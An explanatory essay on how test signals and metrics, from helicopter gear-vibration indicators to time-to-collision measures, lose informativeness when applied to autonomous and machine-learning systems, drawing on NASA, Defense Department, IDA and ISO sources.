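# When test signals and metrics fail for autonomous and machine-learning systems

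## What makes a test signal informative?

Test and evaluation is the branch of engineering that determines whether a system works as intended, both during development and in use. Testers can seldom observe the start of a failure directly, so they infer the system's condition from what they can measure, such as vibration, speed, temperature, elapsed time or the number of errors. For machines and conventional software, they base this inference on long experience of how such systems break. The inference is less reliable for self-driving cars, weapons that select their own targets and software built by machine learning, which can fail by making a bad decision even when their equipment is working properly.

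A signal is a quantity that testers record from a system or its surroundings during a test or in operation. A metric is a number that they compute from one or more signals and use to judge the system. Instrumentation is whatever does the recording, such as sensors, clocks and logging code. A signal is informative about a particular kind of failure if learning its value changes how probable that failure is. The same recording can therefore be excellent evidence about a damaged gear but useless for detecting a wrong turn.

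### Three conventional cases

Gears carry engine power to a helicopter's rotor, so their condition directly affects flight safety. Two meshing gears vibrate even when undamaged, mainly at a frequency equal to the shaft speed multiplied by the number of teeth. When the surface of a tooth begins to pit, the tooth meets its partner slightly differently, which adds a disturbance to the vibration that repeats with every revolution. The measurement is physically linked to the failure because the damage itself changes the signal.

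Lewicki, Dempsey and colleagues (2010), in *Gear Fault Detection Effectiveness as Applied to Tooth Surface Pitting Fatigue Damage*, measured how strong that link is. They ran 24 sets of gears on a rig at NASA's Glenn Research Center until the tooth surfaces failed or wear ended the test. Accelerometers on the gear housings supplied the signal, ten seconds of it in every minute. Tachometers marked each turn of the shafts, which allowed a computer to average the recording over hundreds of revolutions and so suppress noise unrelated to the rotation. From the averaged trace the team computed three metrics:

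- RMS (root mean square) is the overall strength of the vibration.
- FM4 strips out the frequencies that healthy meshing produces and measures how peaked the remainder is.
- NA4 works on a similar remainder but scales it by the average variance of all earlier readings from the same gears, which keeps it rising as damage spreads.

Inspectors, rather than any of these metrics, determined whether a gear had failed. They examined the gears at intervals, looking for a continuous stretch of pitting at least 0.1 inch long on any tooth. Seventeen of the 24 sets failed by this rule. The rule is a test oracle, meaning a rule or procedure for deciding whether observed behaviour is acceptable. William Howden, who introduced the term in 1978, later listed tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results as examples of oracles, in a passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense quotes.

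Ground truth is the correct answer or true state against which testers compare an output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat it as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. A practical oracle can therefore err in two directions. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct; in general no oracle is both. Testers grade signals against an oracle, so its errors can affect the grades. If inspectors overlook a pitted gear tooth, for example, they will record a correct alarm as false. This can happen even though gears are an easy case, because someone can take the part out and look at it.

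Branch coverage is the share of a program's branch outcomes that the tests have exercised, where a branch is a point at which a condition sends the program one way or another. A tool measures it by inserting counters into the code. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a reference guide to software engineering, describes testing as running a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. Coverage shows which parts of the program those cases missed. Low coverage is good evidence that the testing is incomplete, because no test can reveal a mistake in code that no test runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a test can run faulty code and still pass. For example, if a routine should square its input but doubles it instead, a test with the input 2 runs the whole routine, gets 4, and passes. For a learned system, there is the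 further question of what coverage could mean.

A web service's response time can be measured with just two timestamps, one when a request arrives and one when the answer leaves. Barr and colleagues count execution time as an observation just as they do a program's output, its power consumption and the heat given off. Response time requires hardly any inference. If the service has promised an answer within two seconds, a three-second answer is the failure, and the oracle is a comparison with that limit. The weak point is the step from signal to metric. If 99 requests take a tenth of a second each and one takes ten seconds, the mean is about 0.2 seconds, well within the limit, even though one user waited ten seconds. Response time can also rise before an overloaded service stops answering, which makes it an early symptom of failure, like vibration in a gearbox.

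### How much a flag changes the odds

Testers usually put a signal to work by setting a threshold, beyond which the monitoring equipment raises a flag. Two rates describe how good the flag is. Sensitivity is the share of failures that it catches; the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives "recall" and "probability of detection" as other names for it. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the signal flags. Neither is of much use alone, since an alarm that never stops ringing has a sensitivity of 100%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

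likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate

A ratio of 1 means that flags are as common among sound systems as among failing ones, so that a flag is no evidence either way. Above 1, the ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of failure:

odds of failure after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 gearboxes, 20 are about to fail. A vibration alarm flags 18 of these 20, a sensitivity of 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 healthy ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Before the alarm result is known, the odds that a given gearbox is about to fail are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 18, giving 18 to 49, so the probability of failure rises from 2% to 18/67, or about 27%.

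This is a good alarm even though nearly three in four of its flags are false. Mechanics who open the 67 flagged gearboxes will find 18 of the 20 that are about to fail. Only two of the 933 unflagged gearboxes, roughly 0.2%, are about to fail, so the absence of a flag is also informative.

The 27% depends on the fleet as much as on the alarm. On a test rig where half the gearboxes are damaged, the same alarm is right about 95% of the time it flags one. In a fleet where one gearbox in 10,000 is failing, less than 0.2% of flagged gearboxes are failing. The likelihood ratio is 18 in all three settings, provided that the two rates stay the same. If a tester reports only how often the alarms were right, that figure partly reflects the share of faulty units in the test.

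A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Lewicki and colleagues drew these curves for their three metrics and chose thresholds near the point that best combines a high hit rate with few false alarms. The rates below come from their work, and dividing them gives the likelihood ratios.

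| Metric | Damage | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | one or a few teeth | 0.74 | 0.14 | about 5 |
| FM4 | one or a few teeth | 0.61 | 0.06 | about 10 |
| NA4 | one or a few teeth | 0.99 | under 0.01 | above 99 |
| RMS | many teeth | 0.59 | 0.16 | about 4 |
| FM4 | many teeth | 0.77 | 0.05 | about 15 |
| NA4 | many teeth | 0.99 | under 0.01 | above 99 |

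When only a few teeth have pitted, RMS detects more of the damage than FM4, but an RMS alarm is weaker evidence of damage because RMS raises false alarms more than twice as often. All these figures probably overstate how well the metrics perform, because the team chose the thresholds on the same data it used to score them. The rates also come from bell curves fitted to minute-by-minute readings from only five gear sets for the upper half of the table and nine for the lower. The fit was poor for NA4, whose readings rise sharply as damage grows. For many-tooth damage, the fitted curves gave it a sensitivity of 0.85, which the team corrected to 0.99 after examining the readings directly.

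### Correlation, and where it holds

A test signal can be informative without having anything to do with the cause of a failure. It just needs to correlate with failure, and that correlation may hold only in the population and conditions in which it was measured.

For the NASA rig, the team used five gear sets to derive an RMS threshold of 4.24 g (g being the acceleration due to gravity) for damage to a few teeth. Across all 24 sets, average RMS in healthy running ranged from 2.53 to 10.73 g. It was above 4.24 g in 13 of them, so more than half of the sets would have triggered an alarm for much of their healthy life. RMS varied more between gear sets of the same design on the same rig than it typically changed when a set was damaged.

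Other causes can also change a signal. The rig's sensor for metal particles in the oil responded to all 17 failures, measuring about 40 milligrams of debris by the end of a typical test. But oil from both sides of the rig ran through that one sensor, so a failing gear on the left raised the reading for a sound gear on the right. Failures on one side also affected the vibration readings from the other. The signal correlated with damage, but anyone who used it to judge the condition of one gear could have removed the wrong one.

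Moving from rig to aircraft made a larger difference. FM4 had done well on test stands with single-tooth faults, and the US Army adopted it as a main indicator of gear health on its helicopters. Antolick, Branning and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet*, later reviewed more than five years of fleet records. They found a very high rate of false alarms, some caused by unusual tooth contact patterns that posed no danger to the aircraft. They also compiled cases of confirmed damage, nearly all from one gearbox type on the Apache helicopter. Of the 12 cases with usable data, standard FM4 responded to two, and NA4, which had been close to perfect on the NASA rig, responded to eight.

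The way the metrics work partly explains these results. FM4 rises when one tooth is damaged but falls as the damage spreads, because its formula divides by a measure of the signal's overall energy, which also grows. NA4 needs an unbroken history of the same gears, but the onboard equipment cannot detect when a mechanic has replaced the gearbox. NA4 is also sensitive to changes in torque, which occur constantly in helicopter flight. A simpler metric, the sideband index, averages the strength of the frequencies just either side of the meshing frequency. It responded in 13 of 14 damaged cases, a sensitivity of 93%, but the comparison included only damaged gears and so gives no false-alarm rate. All the damaged gears were spiral bevel gears, and Antolick and colleagues allow that FM4 may still suit other types.

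Engineers therefore try to measure a correlation under the conditions in which they will rely on it. *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) describes tests in which engineers run a part with a known fault under loads comparable to those in service and record what the monitoring equipment detects. Similarly, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), measurements of a model against its training data are valid for operations only if those data represent the conditions of deployment. The committee concedes that no single dataset can capture every real-world situation.

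### Terms for systems that decide and learn

An autonomous system uses information about its surroundings to choose its own actions within a given task. For example, an undersea vehicle is autonomous if it works out its own way around an obstacle rather than following a preset heading. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence, which is one means of carrying out the task.

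Machine learning is a way of building software in which a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose model to fit many examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. A typical example is a program that learns to recognise tumours from scans that doctors have labelled.

A system is opaque if the reasons for its outputs cannot be read from its design or code. Many learned systems are opaque. Models that interpret images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense observes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model solves. Opacity and autonomy can occur separately. A route planner made of hand-written rules may be autonomous without being opaque, while the tumour program is opaque but takes no action.

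In a recorded-data test, testers compare a system's outputs with stored answers, and the outputs do not affect later inputs. The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017, was a test of this kind. The organisers held back the correct labels for a set of test images and scored each entry against them, and a wrong guess about one image did not affect the next image. The 2012 winner, a program called AlexNet, failed to include the right label in its first five guesses for 15.3% of the images. According to the National Academies, that error rate was more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's.

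In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the situations it faces next. If a self-driving car on a test track brakes half a second late, it gets closer to the vehicle ahead and must then respond from that shorter distance.

The term "signal-based" has no settled meaning. In industrial fault diagnosis, *A survey of fault diagnosis and fault-tolerant techniques* (Gao, Cecati and Ding, 2015) contrasts signal-based methods with model-based ones. Another survey, *From model, signal to knowledge* (2013), has a third class, knowledge-based methods. Roughly, a signal-based method in that literature looks for signs of a fault in the measurements themselves, while a model-based method compares the measurements with the predictions of a mathematical model of the machine. Here the term is broader and covers any testing that judges a system by quantities recorded from it or its surroundings,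 whether the analyst then applies a threshold, a physical model or a learned classifier.

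## Why can a good signal stop being informative when the system makes its own decisions?

Suppose a haulage firm fits the vibration alarm from the gearbox example to 1,000 self-driving trucks. Each truck goes out on one mission, and 20 fail, as in the gearbox fleet. Only two of these failures start in a gearbox. In the other 18, the machinery works but the truck makes a wrong decision, such as driving into a flooded underpass or waiting all night behind a parked van.

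The alarm responds to gearboxes exactly as before. It flags 90% of failing gearboxes, or 1.8 of the two on average. The other 18 failures are trucks that decide wrongly but have sound gearboxes. The alarm flags 5% of sound gearboxes, which adds 0.9, so it flags about 2.7 of the 20 failures.

| | Gearbox fleet | Self-driving trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Failures that start in a gearbox | 20 | 2 |
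| Failures that the alarm flags | 18 | 2.7 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 13.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 2.7 |
| Chance of failure after a flag | 27% | 5% |
| Chance of failure without a flag | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The alarm still detects bad gearboxes. If the question is whether a gearbox is about to fail, the likelihood ratio is 18 in both fleets, and the mechanics have every reason to keep the alarm. But the mix of failures has changed, so the alarm now says little about whether a mission will succeed. If *m* is the share of failures that start in a gearbox, then

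likelihood ratio for mission failure = 18*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 17*m*

The ratio is 18 when *m* is 1, 2.7 when *m* is 0.1, and 1 when *m* is 0, at which point a flag provides no evidence. Better maintenance lowers *m*, so fixing gearbox problems also makes the alarm less useful for predicting the failures that remain. The formula assumes that wrong decisions don't affect vibration. If a truck misjudges the road and bumps over a kerb, it might shake its gearbox enough to set off the alarm, which would make the ratio somewhat higher.

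### Failure without a fault

Engineers who monitor machines mostly look for faults, such as a cracked gear tooth or a dead sensor. The car industry's standard ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), follows the same approach. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment, and it assumes that the equipment is safe if it does what its designers intended. A companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers cases in which that assumption is wrong and a vehicle behaves hazardously without such a malfunction.

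ISO attributes such behaviour to one of two kinds of functional insufficiency. The first, an insufficiency of specification, is a gap in what the designers asked for. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If engineers write that the arm shall not touch any object on a list, the arm can meet its specification and still hit something that nobody listed.

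*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces a definition of a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis of failures in AI-enabled driving, gives the example of an object detector that misses too many obstacles. The detector works, but not well enough, and it may do no harm for a long time, until the vehicle meets what ISO calls a triggering condition, a combination of circumstances that exposes the weakness. A pale trailer against a bright sky might be one. A tester who monitors only voltages, temperatures and error codes could see the same readings before and during a dangerous manoeuvre.

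The definitions in the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) are circular, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. The standard says that functional insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour under triggering conditions, but it defines both insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of hazardous behaviour. Testers therefore cannot use its vocabulary alone to decide whether a particular manoeuvre was hazardous, and need a separate test oracle. ISO also acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different countermeasures. Neither point affects the problem for signals, which is that equipment can behave dangerously while all its parts are in their normal condition.

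### Gaps between test points

David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, wrote *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) about test and evaluation (T&E). He advised testers to look for the attributes that make a system's behaviour unpredictable instead of worrying about a formal definition of autonomy. He named five: an explosion in the number of possible situations, responses that are not smooth, lack of transparency, behaviour that changes over time, and emergent behaviour, which appears when parts interact.

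Testers can skip cases when a system's response changes smoothly. If a truck's brakes stop it in 19 metres from 50 km/h and in 38 metres from 70 km/h, an engineer can be confident, because of the physics of braking, that the stopping distance from 60 km/h lies in between. But a camera system that recognises a pedestrian at 20 and 40 metres may miss her at 30, for example if glare from a street lamp falls across the image there. Likewise, testers who have measured a warning signal's sensitivity at 20 and 40 metres may still not know it at 30.

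Testers can respond by running more tests where the behaviour changes fastest. Tate describes a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that does this. It uses Gaussian process regression to fit a statistical surface to results from simulations of the autonomy software. Where the surface is steep, a small change in conditions makes a large difference to performance, so the tool assigns extra tests there while still covering the rest. The tool can only target steep regions that show up in the simulation results, so it may miss a narrow pocket of failure between two simulated points.

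*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, argues that many of these supposed jumps are in the testers' understanding, not in the system. In many places, a kerb or bank raises the ground at the edge of the road. A self-driving car trained and tested there might learn to find the edge by looking for the rise, and it would do well in every test. On a cliff road the ground does not rise at the edge, so the car would drive off. Testers would see good behaviour suddenly turn bad, although the car had applied the same rule throughout.

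Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to search for behaviour they failed to predict, good or bad. An unexpected success, as much as an unexpected failure, is a sign that the testers have misunderstood how the system decides. Bad behaviour that testers can predict may be less of a problem, since commanders can plan around it.

### Too many combinations

The Department of Defense lists about 25 factors of weather, terrain and background activity that can affect an autonomous system, from humidity to wildlife. If each factor could take only three values, say low, medium and high, there would be 3²⁵ combinations, or about 847 billion. Testing one combination per second would take about 27,000 years. This count leaves out enemies, teammates and the timing of events. The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily run to billions or trillions.

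Conventional machines also meet far more conditions than anyone can test. Testers cope with design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing a small number of test points that support conclusions about a whole range of conditions. These methods work best when testers know which factors matter. Porter and colleagues note that aerospace engineers are very confident that the factors they vary in flight tests govern how an aircraft flies, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the measurements. With an opaque system, testers may vary the light and the weather while the system bases its decisions on something else that happened to stay constant. Tate likewise says that testers do not know what all the factors are.

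Irregular responses are much harder to deal with when there are many possible situations. With only a few hundred, testers could try each one, however erratic the system. With billions, they would have to test a sample and interpolate, which works only if the response is smooth.

Simulation helps, and it has become faster. In 2020 Porter and colleagues reported that one fairly high-priority military programme had detailed simulations that ran slower than real time. By 2025 the Department of Defense described simulations that run faster than real time and can examine an autonomous system over trillions of scenarios. Even with faster simulations, there is still what Porter and colleagues describe as a catch-22. A simulation has to reproduce the features of the world that affect the system's decisions, but when the system is opaque, testers often run the simulation partly to find out what those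 features are. A simulated cliff road would have exposed the problem with the car that looked for rising ground, but only if someone had first realised that the height of the roadside mattered.

### Behaviour that changes after the test

A software update can change how a whole fleet of trucks behaves overnight, whereas gears usually wear gradually. Suppose a long halt usually means that the route planner is stuck, so operators treat long halts as a warning. The manufacturer then issues an update that makes the trucks wait longer for pedestrians. Most long halts are now harmless, so the warning's false-alarm rate has risen, although the monitoring equipment hasn't changed.

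Some systems also keep learning while in use, and the Department of Defense describes test results for such a system as only a snapshot. It gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it could matter on a mission across other brown terrain. The department also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning gradually replaces nearly everything the system learned in its original training. What the system learned about rare situations is especially at risk, because it seldom meets them in ordinary use, and these may be the situations that testers worked hardest on.

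The standard precaution is regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. Tate thinks that if a system learns in operation, testers would also have to predict how later learning might alter its behaviour, whereas operational testing has traditionally judged a system as it is at the time of the test.

Porter and colleagues advised the Department of Defense not to pursue "continuous learning" systems for now. They consider the term a misnomer, since such a system changes continuously and may get worse. They proposed that systems instead record unfamiliar experiences for engineers to check and use in periodic retraining, with each new version tested before release. This gives testers a fixed version to examine, but they still have to repeat the regression tests for each release, and Porter and colleagues saw no clear way to do that robustly,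 cheaply and quickly.

### Other agents

Two self-driving trucks approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each has a rule to give way to oncoming traffic, and each passed its tests when driving alone. Both stop and wait for the other to cross. Their engines are idling normally, their sensors have a clear view and they are a safe distance apart, so none of these recordings shows the failure, which arises only from the interaction between the two trucks.

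This fits Porter and colleagues' definition of emergence, in which interacting parts produce effects that none of them has alone. It can happen even when the systems do not communicate or detect one another. One system's actions can create a situation that a second never met in training, and the second system's odd response can then disturb a third. Testing every pair may not be enough, because some effects need three or more systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Porter and colleagues suggest ranking the possible interactions by how likely they are, how much the mission depends on them and how rigidly the systems behave, then simulating the highest-ranked ones first.

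Some of the other agents may be hostile. Tate gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly triggers an unmanned aircraft's collision-avoidance routine by flying or placing something close to it. If testers counted successful avoidance manoeuvres, the aircraft's score would keep rising while its mission failed.

People are also agents, and Tate asserts, without offering proof, that a machine that works with them in real time needs a more sophisticated safety argument than a fully autonomous one, because people add new factors and many more possible situations. Teamwork also makes the results harder to interpret. Tate compares this to football or basketball, where the score is public but it can be very hard to tell which players, or which of their actions, are winning or losing the games.

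### The missing operator

Mechanical signals used to be good enough partly because a person dealt with the problems they did not cover. For example, a driver who sees deep water in an underpass turns round, so the trip is recorded as a detour, whereas a self-driving truck might have had an accident. The Department of Defense describes conventional systems as relying on a person to observe the conditions and adjust the equipment to reach the objective safely. Tate adds that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both on the test range and in service.

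Operators also compensate for the poor fit between different pieces of equipment, a role Porter and colleagues call "lubricant", and find uses that the designers never planned. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do so with the same bomb. An autonomous weapon would have no crew on board to do this, so testers would have to establish whether it could cope with the new task.

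A test that works well for people can be less informative for machines. Porter and colleagues compare a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test with a self-driving car. The examiner needs only an eye test and a short drive because the teenager has the same basic abilities to see and move as other people and has used them every day for years. The examiner can also assume that the teenager does not want to die. None of this is true of the car, so passing the same short drive is much weaker evidence that it can drive.

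A human supervisor in the vehicle restores only part of the protection. ISO mentions drivers who stop paying attention while using a Level 2 system, which controls steering and speed but relies on the driver to watch the road.

### Right behaviour for the right reasons

Lack of transparency, the remaining item among Tate's five attributes, is central to his argument about what testers should try to find out. Before the armed forces can use a system, somebody has to make an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is dependable enough for a particular setting. The evidence has traditionally come from exhaustive tests, mathematical proofs about software, designed experiments, automatic monitors and trained human operators. Tate argues that this approach fails for autonomous systems. Exhaustive tests are infeasible, and testers cannot rely on designed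 experiments alone. Monitors interact with the functions they are meant to guard, which creates more to test.

An assurance case must therefore cover many situations that nobody has tried. A good result in one situation does not by itself show what will happen in another. Tate proposes that testers look for right behaviour for the right reasons, since a system's reasons also apply in cases that the test programme leaves out. Testers need evidence that perception, reasoning and planning are working as intended, as well as evidence of good results.

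The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle whose vision software triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. On a test route where stop signs are the only red objects, this vehicle and one that recognises the signs properly would both stop in all the right places, so the test results could not distinguish them. Once testers know that the software responds only to the colour, they can predict without further trials that the vehicle will stop for a red advertisement and may miss a faded sign.

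Porter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a pressure-triggered landmine and a sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both decide when to attack without asking an operator. The landmine needs no elaborate test programme because engineers understand exactly what sets it off and can infer that it will not distinguish a legitimate target from anyone else who steps on it. They would have to find out how the robot identifies enemies and judges their distance before they could make comparable predictions about it.

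Tate's briefing presents an argument, but no experiment showing that testers who know a system's reasons predict its failures better. The argument is persuasive about the limits of test results, but testers can know a system's reasons and those reasons can still be bad. Porter and colleagues mention a car that finds the edge of the road by its painted lines. Its reason is clear, but the car will fail on gravel. A sound method can also fail because the software carries it out badly. Testers also have to find out what the reasons are, and for an opaque system they may need instruments that record its internal processing. Porter and colleagues stress that tests can refute an account of how a system decides but cannot prove it. Knowing the reasons can help testers decide where to look and how far to generalise, but they still have to run tests.

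Tate also says that autonomous systems without the five troublesome attributes pose no new problems of assurance, and that the degree of autonomy is a poor guide to how hard a system will be to test. Designed experiments, observational studies, surveys and simulation all remain useful. Similarly, ISO's standard is not intended for existing functions with well-established and trusted methods of verification, such as airbags and stability control, even though airbags deploy without human approval.

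### Three kinds of decision

To work out what to measure, Porter and colleagues divide a system's decisions into three kinds. They start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory of problem solving, in which a problem-solver has a goal, forms a picture of the current situation and picks a step towards the goal. A system has executive autonomy if it sets its own goals, including intermediate goals and limits on how to reach them. It has perceptual autonomy if it judges what the situation is, and procedural autonomy if it chooses the next action.

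The division applies to individual tasks, since a system can have more freedom in some than in others. For example, a mine-clearing robot might choose its own path and identify the mines, while a person decides whether to disarm them.

The truck in the flooded underpass could have made any of the three kinds of mistake. It may have mistaken the water for wet asphalt (a perceptual error), recognised the flood but put punctuality ahead of safety (an executive error), or tried to avoid the water but chosen too tight a turn (a procedural error). The vibration record could look the same in all three cases.

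Procedural decisions are the easiest to assess, because testers can measure how well the system achieves a given goal. They can check whether an autopilot holds the aircraft's speed and altitude, or how often a missile hits a target selected by a human. Existing metrics are often enough, although testers have to check that a poor result wasn't caused by a false picture of the situation or a bad goal. Testing takes more work when a system handles a complex task entirely through moment-to-moment choices. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, may have worked this way, according to Porter and colleagues. Testers can measure such a system by games won, but they need a very large number of complete games.

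For perceptual decisions, testers compare the system's picture of the world with ground truth, so they have to record the ground truth. If a system reports a tank among trees at 13:09, testers need to know where every tank on the range was at that moment. They often fail to collect such data in enough detail, particularly in trials that last for days. They must also decide how much each kind of error matters, since mistaking an ally for an enemy is worse than getting a person's sex wrong.

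As with the gearbox alarm, the mix of cases matters. Porter and colleagues imagine a mine detector that is 97% accurate in a test with equal numbers of mined and clear routes. If just one route in a hundred is mined in reality, only 17% of the detector's warnings are correct.

Executive decisions are harder to judge from results. A mission can fail because the system pursued a sensible goal badly, and an early choice can close off better options much later. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress along the way. They compare this to American football, where coaches can judge a play by the yards it gains before the game ends. The alternative is to have experts examine how the system chose its goals, as military instructors do when asking a student to explain a questionable tactical decision. This requires the system's reasoning to be open to inspection.

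## Do measurements of vehicle motion show how well a self-driving car drives?

Testers can record how a car moves without knowing anything about the software that drives it. These recordings are most relevant to procedural decisions, because they show how well the car carried out a manoeuvre. But most of the measures come from research on human drivers. Some are informative because people get tired, look away and react slowly, whereas software has different weaknesses.

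### Measures designed for human drivers

*Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021) collected driving measures from 281 papers, mostly about people in simulators or instrumented cars. The most common combination of signal and statistic was the standard deviation of lane position over a stretch of road, where lane position is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. The standard deviation rises when a driver weaves, so researchers use it to study the effects of sleep loss or phone calls.

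A steering reversal is a change in steering direction larger than an angle the researcher chooses, and the count depends heavily on that angle. People who look away from the road tend to drift and then make a large correction, so a high reversal rate can be a sign of distraction. A neural network that issues a new steering command 15 times a second might jitter constantly and have a high reversal rate for reasons unrelated to distraction.

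Headway is the distance or time between a car and the vehicle ahead. A car travelling 30 metres behind another at 20 m/s (72 km/h) has a headway of 1.5 seconds. Headway shows how much time drivers leave themselves to notice a problem and respond.

Hard braking suggests a driver noticed a hazard late. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold for hard braking at 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s², which would stop a car from 60 mph in under five seconds. Some American insurers count hard-braking events when they set premiums.

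Time to collision is the time left before two road users collide if both keep to their present path and speed. *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at junctions, traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. For a car approaching something ahead:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Time to collision and headway complement each other. A car that follows another at the same speed is not closing the gap, so it has no finite time to collision, even if it is dangerously close.

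### The same three seconds for a person and a machine

Suppose a car is 15 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 5 m/s. The time to collision is 15 ÷ 5 = 3 seconds. How dangerous this is depends on how soon the car starts to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, give a formula for the constant braking that just avoids a collision with an object moving at a steady speed:

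braking needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (gap − closing speed × reaction time))

When a vehicle is closing a 15-metre gap at 5 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 7.5 metres before braking. That leaves 7.5 metres, so the driver must brake at 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7 m/s². A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers one metre, which leaves 14 metres, so it must brake at 25 ÷ 28, or about 0.9 m/s².

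The table keeps the time to collision at three seconds and varies the closing speed.

| Closing speed | Gap | Braking needed, 1.5 s reaction | Braking needed, 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 15 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 3.3 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 6.7 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues classify braking up to 2 m/s² as comfortable and anything above 6 m/s² as an emergency. In the last row, the person has to make an emergency stop but the machine does not.

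Because the gap equals closing speed multiplied by time to collision, the formula simplifies to:

braking needed = closing speed ÷ (2 × (time to collision − reaction time))

The machine therefore must brake as hard at 1.7 seconds as the person must at three, whatever the closing speed. If testers keep a three-second threshold designed for people, they will get false alarms in many situations that the machine can handle easily. But if the software takes two seconds to decide that a shape in the road is an obstacle, its effective reaction time is longer than the person's, and the same threshold is too lenient.

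Published thresholds for time to collision also differ. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for AI driving, counts less than 0.5 seconds as unsafe and less than one second as a near miss. Kaul and colleagues class anything from one to two seconds as critical. An approach that gets down to 1.5 seconds is therefore safe by *AgentDrive*'s thresholds but critical by Kaul and colleagues'. At that point, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time could no longer avoid the collision by braking.

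### Obstacles that the car never detected

Calculating time to collision requires the distance to the obstacle. Testers can read the true positions in a simulator, but on the road they often have only the car's own list of detected objects.

If the car fails to detect a stopped lorry 15 metres ahead, the lorry is missing from its list of detected objects. The monitoring software then has no distance to divide by the closing speed, so it reports no conflict, possibly until the impact. The missed detection prevents both the braking and the alarm, so the signal has a sensitivity of zero for this kind of failure, whatever threshold the testers choose.

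The system's perception errors can distort other motion signals in the same way. A car that mistakes a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking could record perfect lane-keeping while it drives between two lanes. Hard braking can be measured from wheel speed, which does not depend on object detection, so it avoids this problem. But a car that fails to detect a lorry will not brake hard for it, so the braking record will not show the failure.

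Kaul and colleagues found examples in public collections of recorded drives, in which people had marked the true positions of surrounding vehicles. One detection program, which combines camera images with laser scans, missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. At the worst moment, avoiding that car would have required braking at 2.4 m/s². Another program reported a nonexistent object for 19 seconds. The time to collision with this object ranged from three to seven seconds, although the only danger was unnecessary braking.

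They propose separate measures for the two errors. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would have required by how long it lasted, which gives a loss of speed. For the 19-second phantom, this loss was 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. Both measures need ground truth, so a car cannot compute them as it drives.

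Even when calculated from true positions, time to collision can make a missed object seem harmless. Among 3,237 missed objects that would have required braking of more than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above four seconds. One reason is that the usual formula assumes constant speeds, while the new measure accounts for a vehicle ahead slowing down. But this is weak evidence of hidden danger, because about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical on one of the two collections were to the side of the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. The filter that selected them ignored lanes and road edges.

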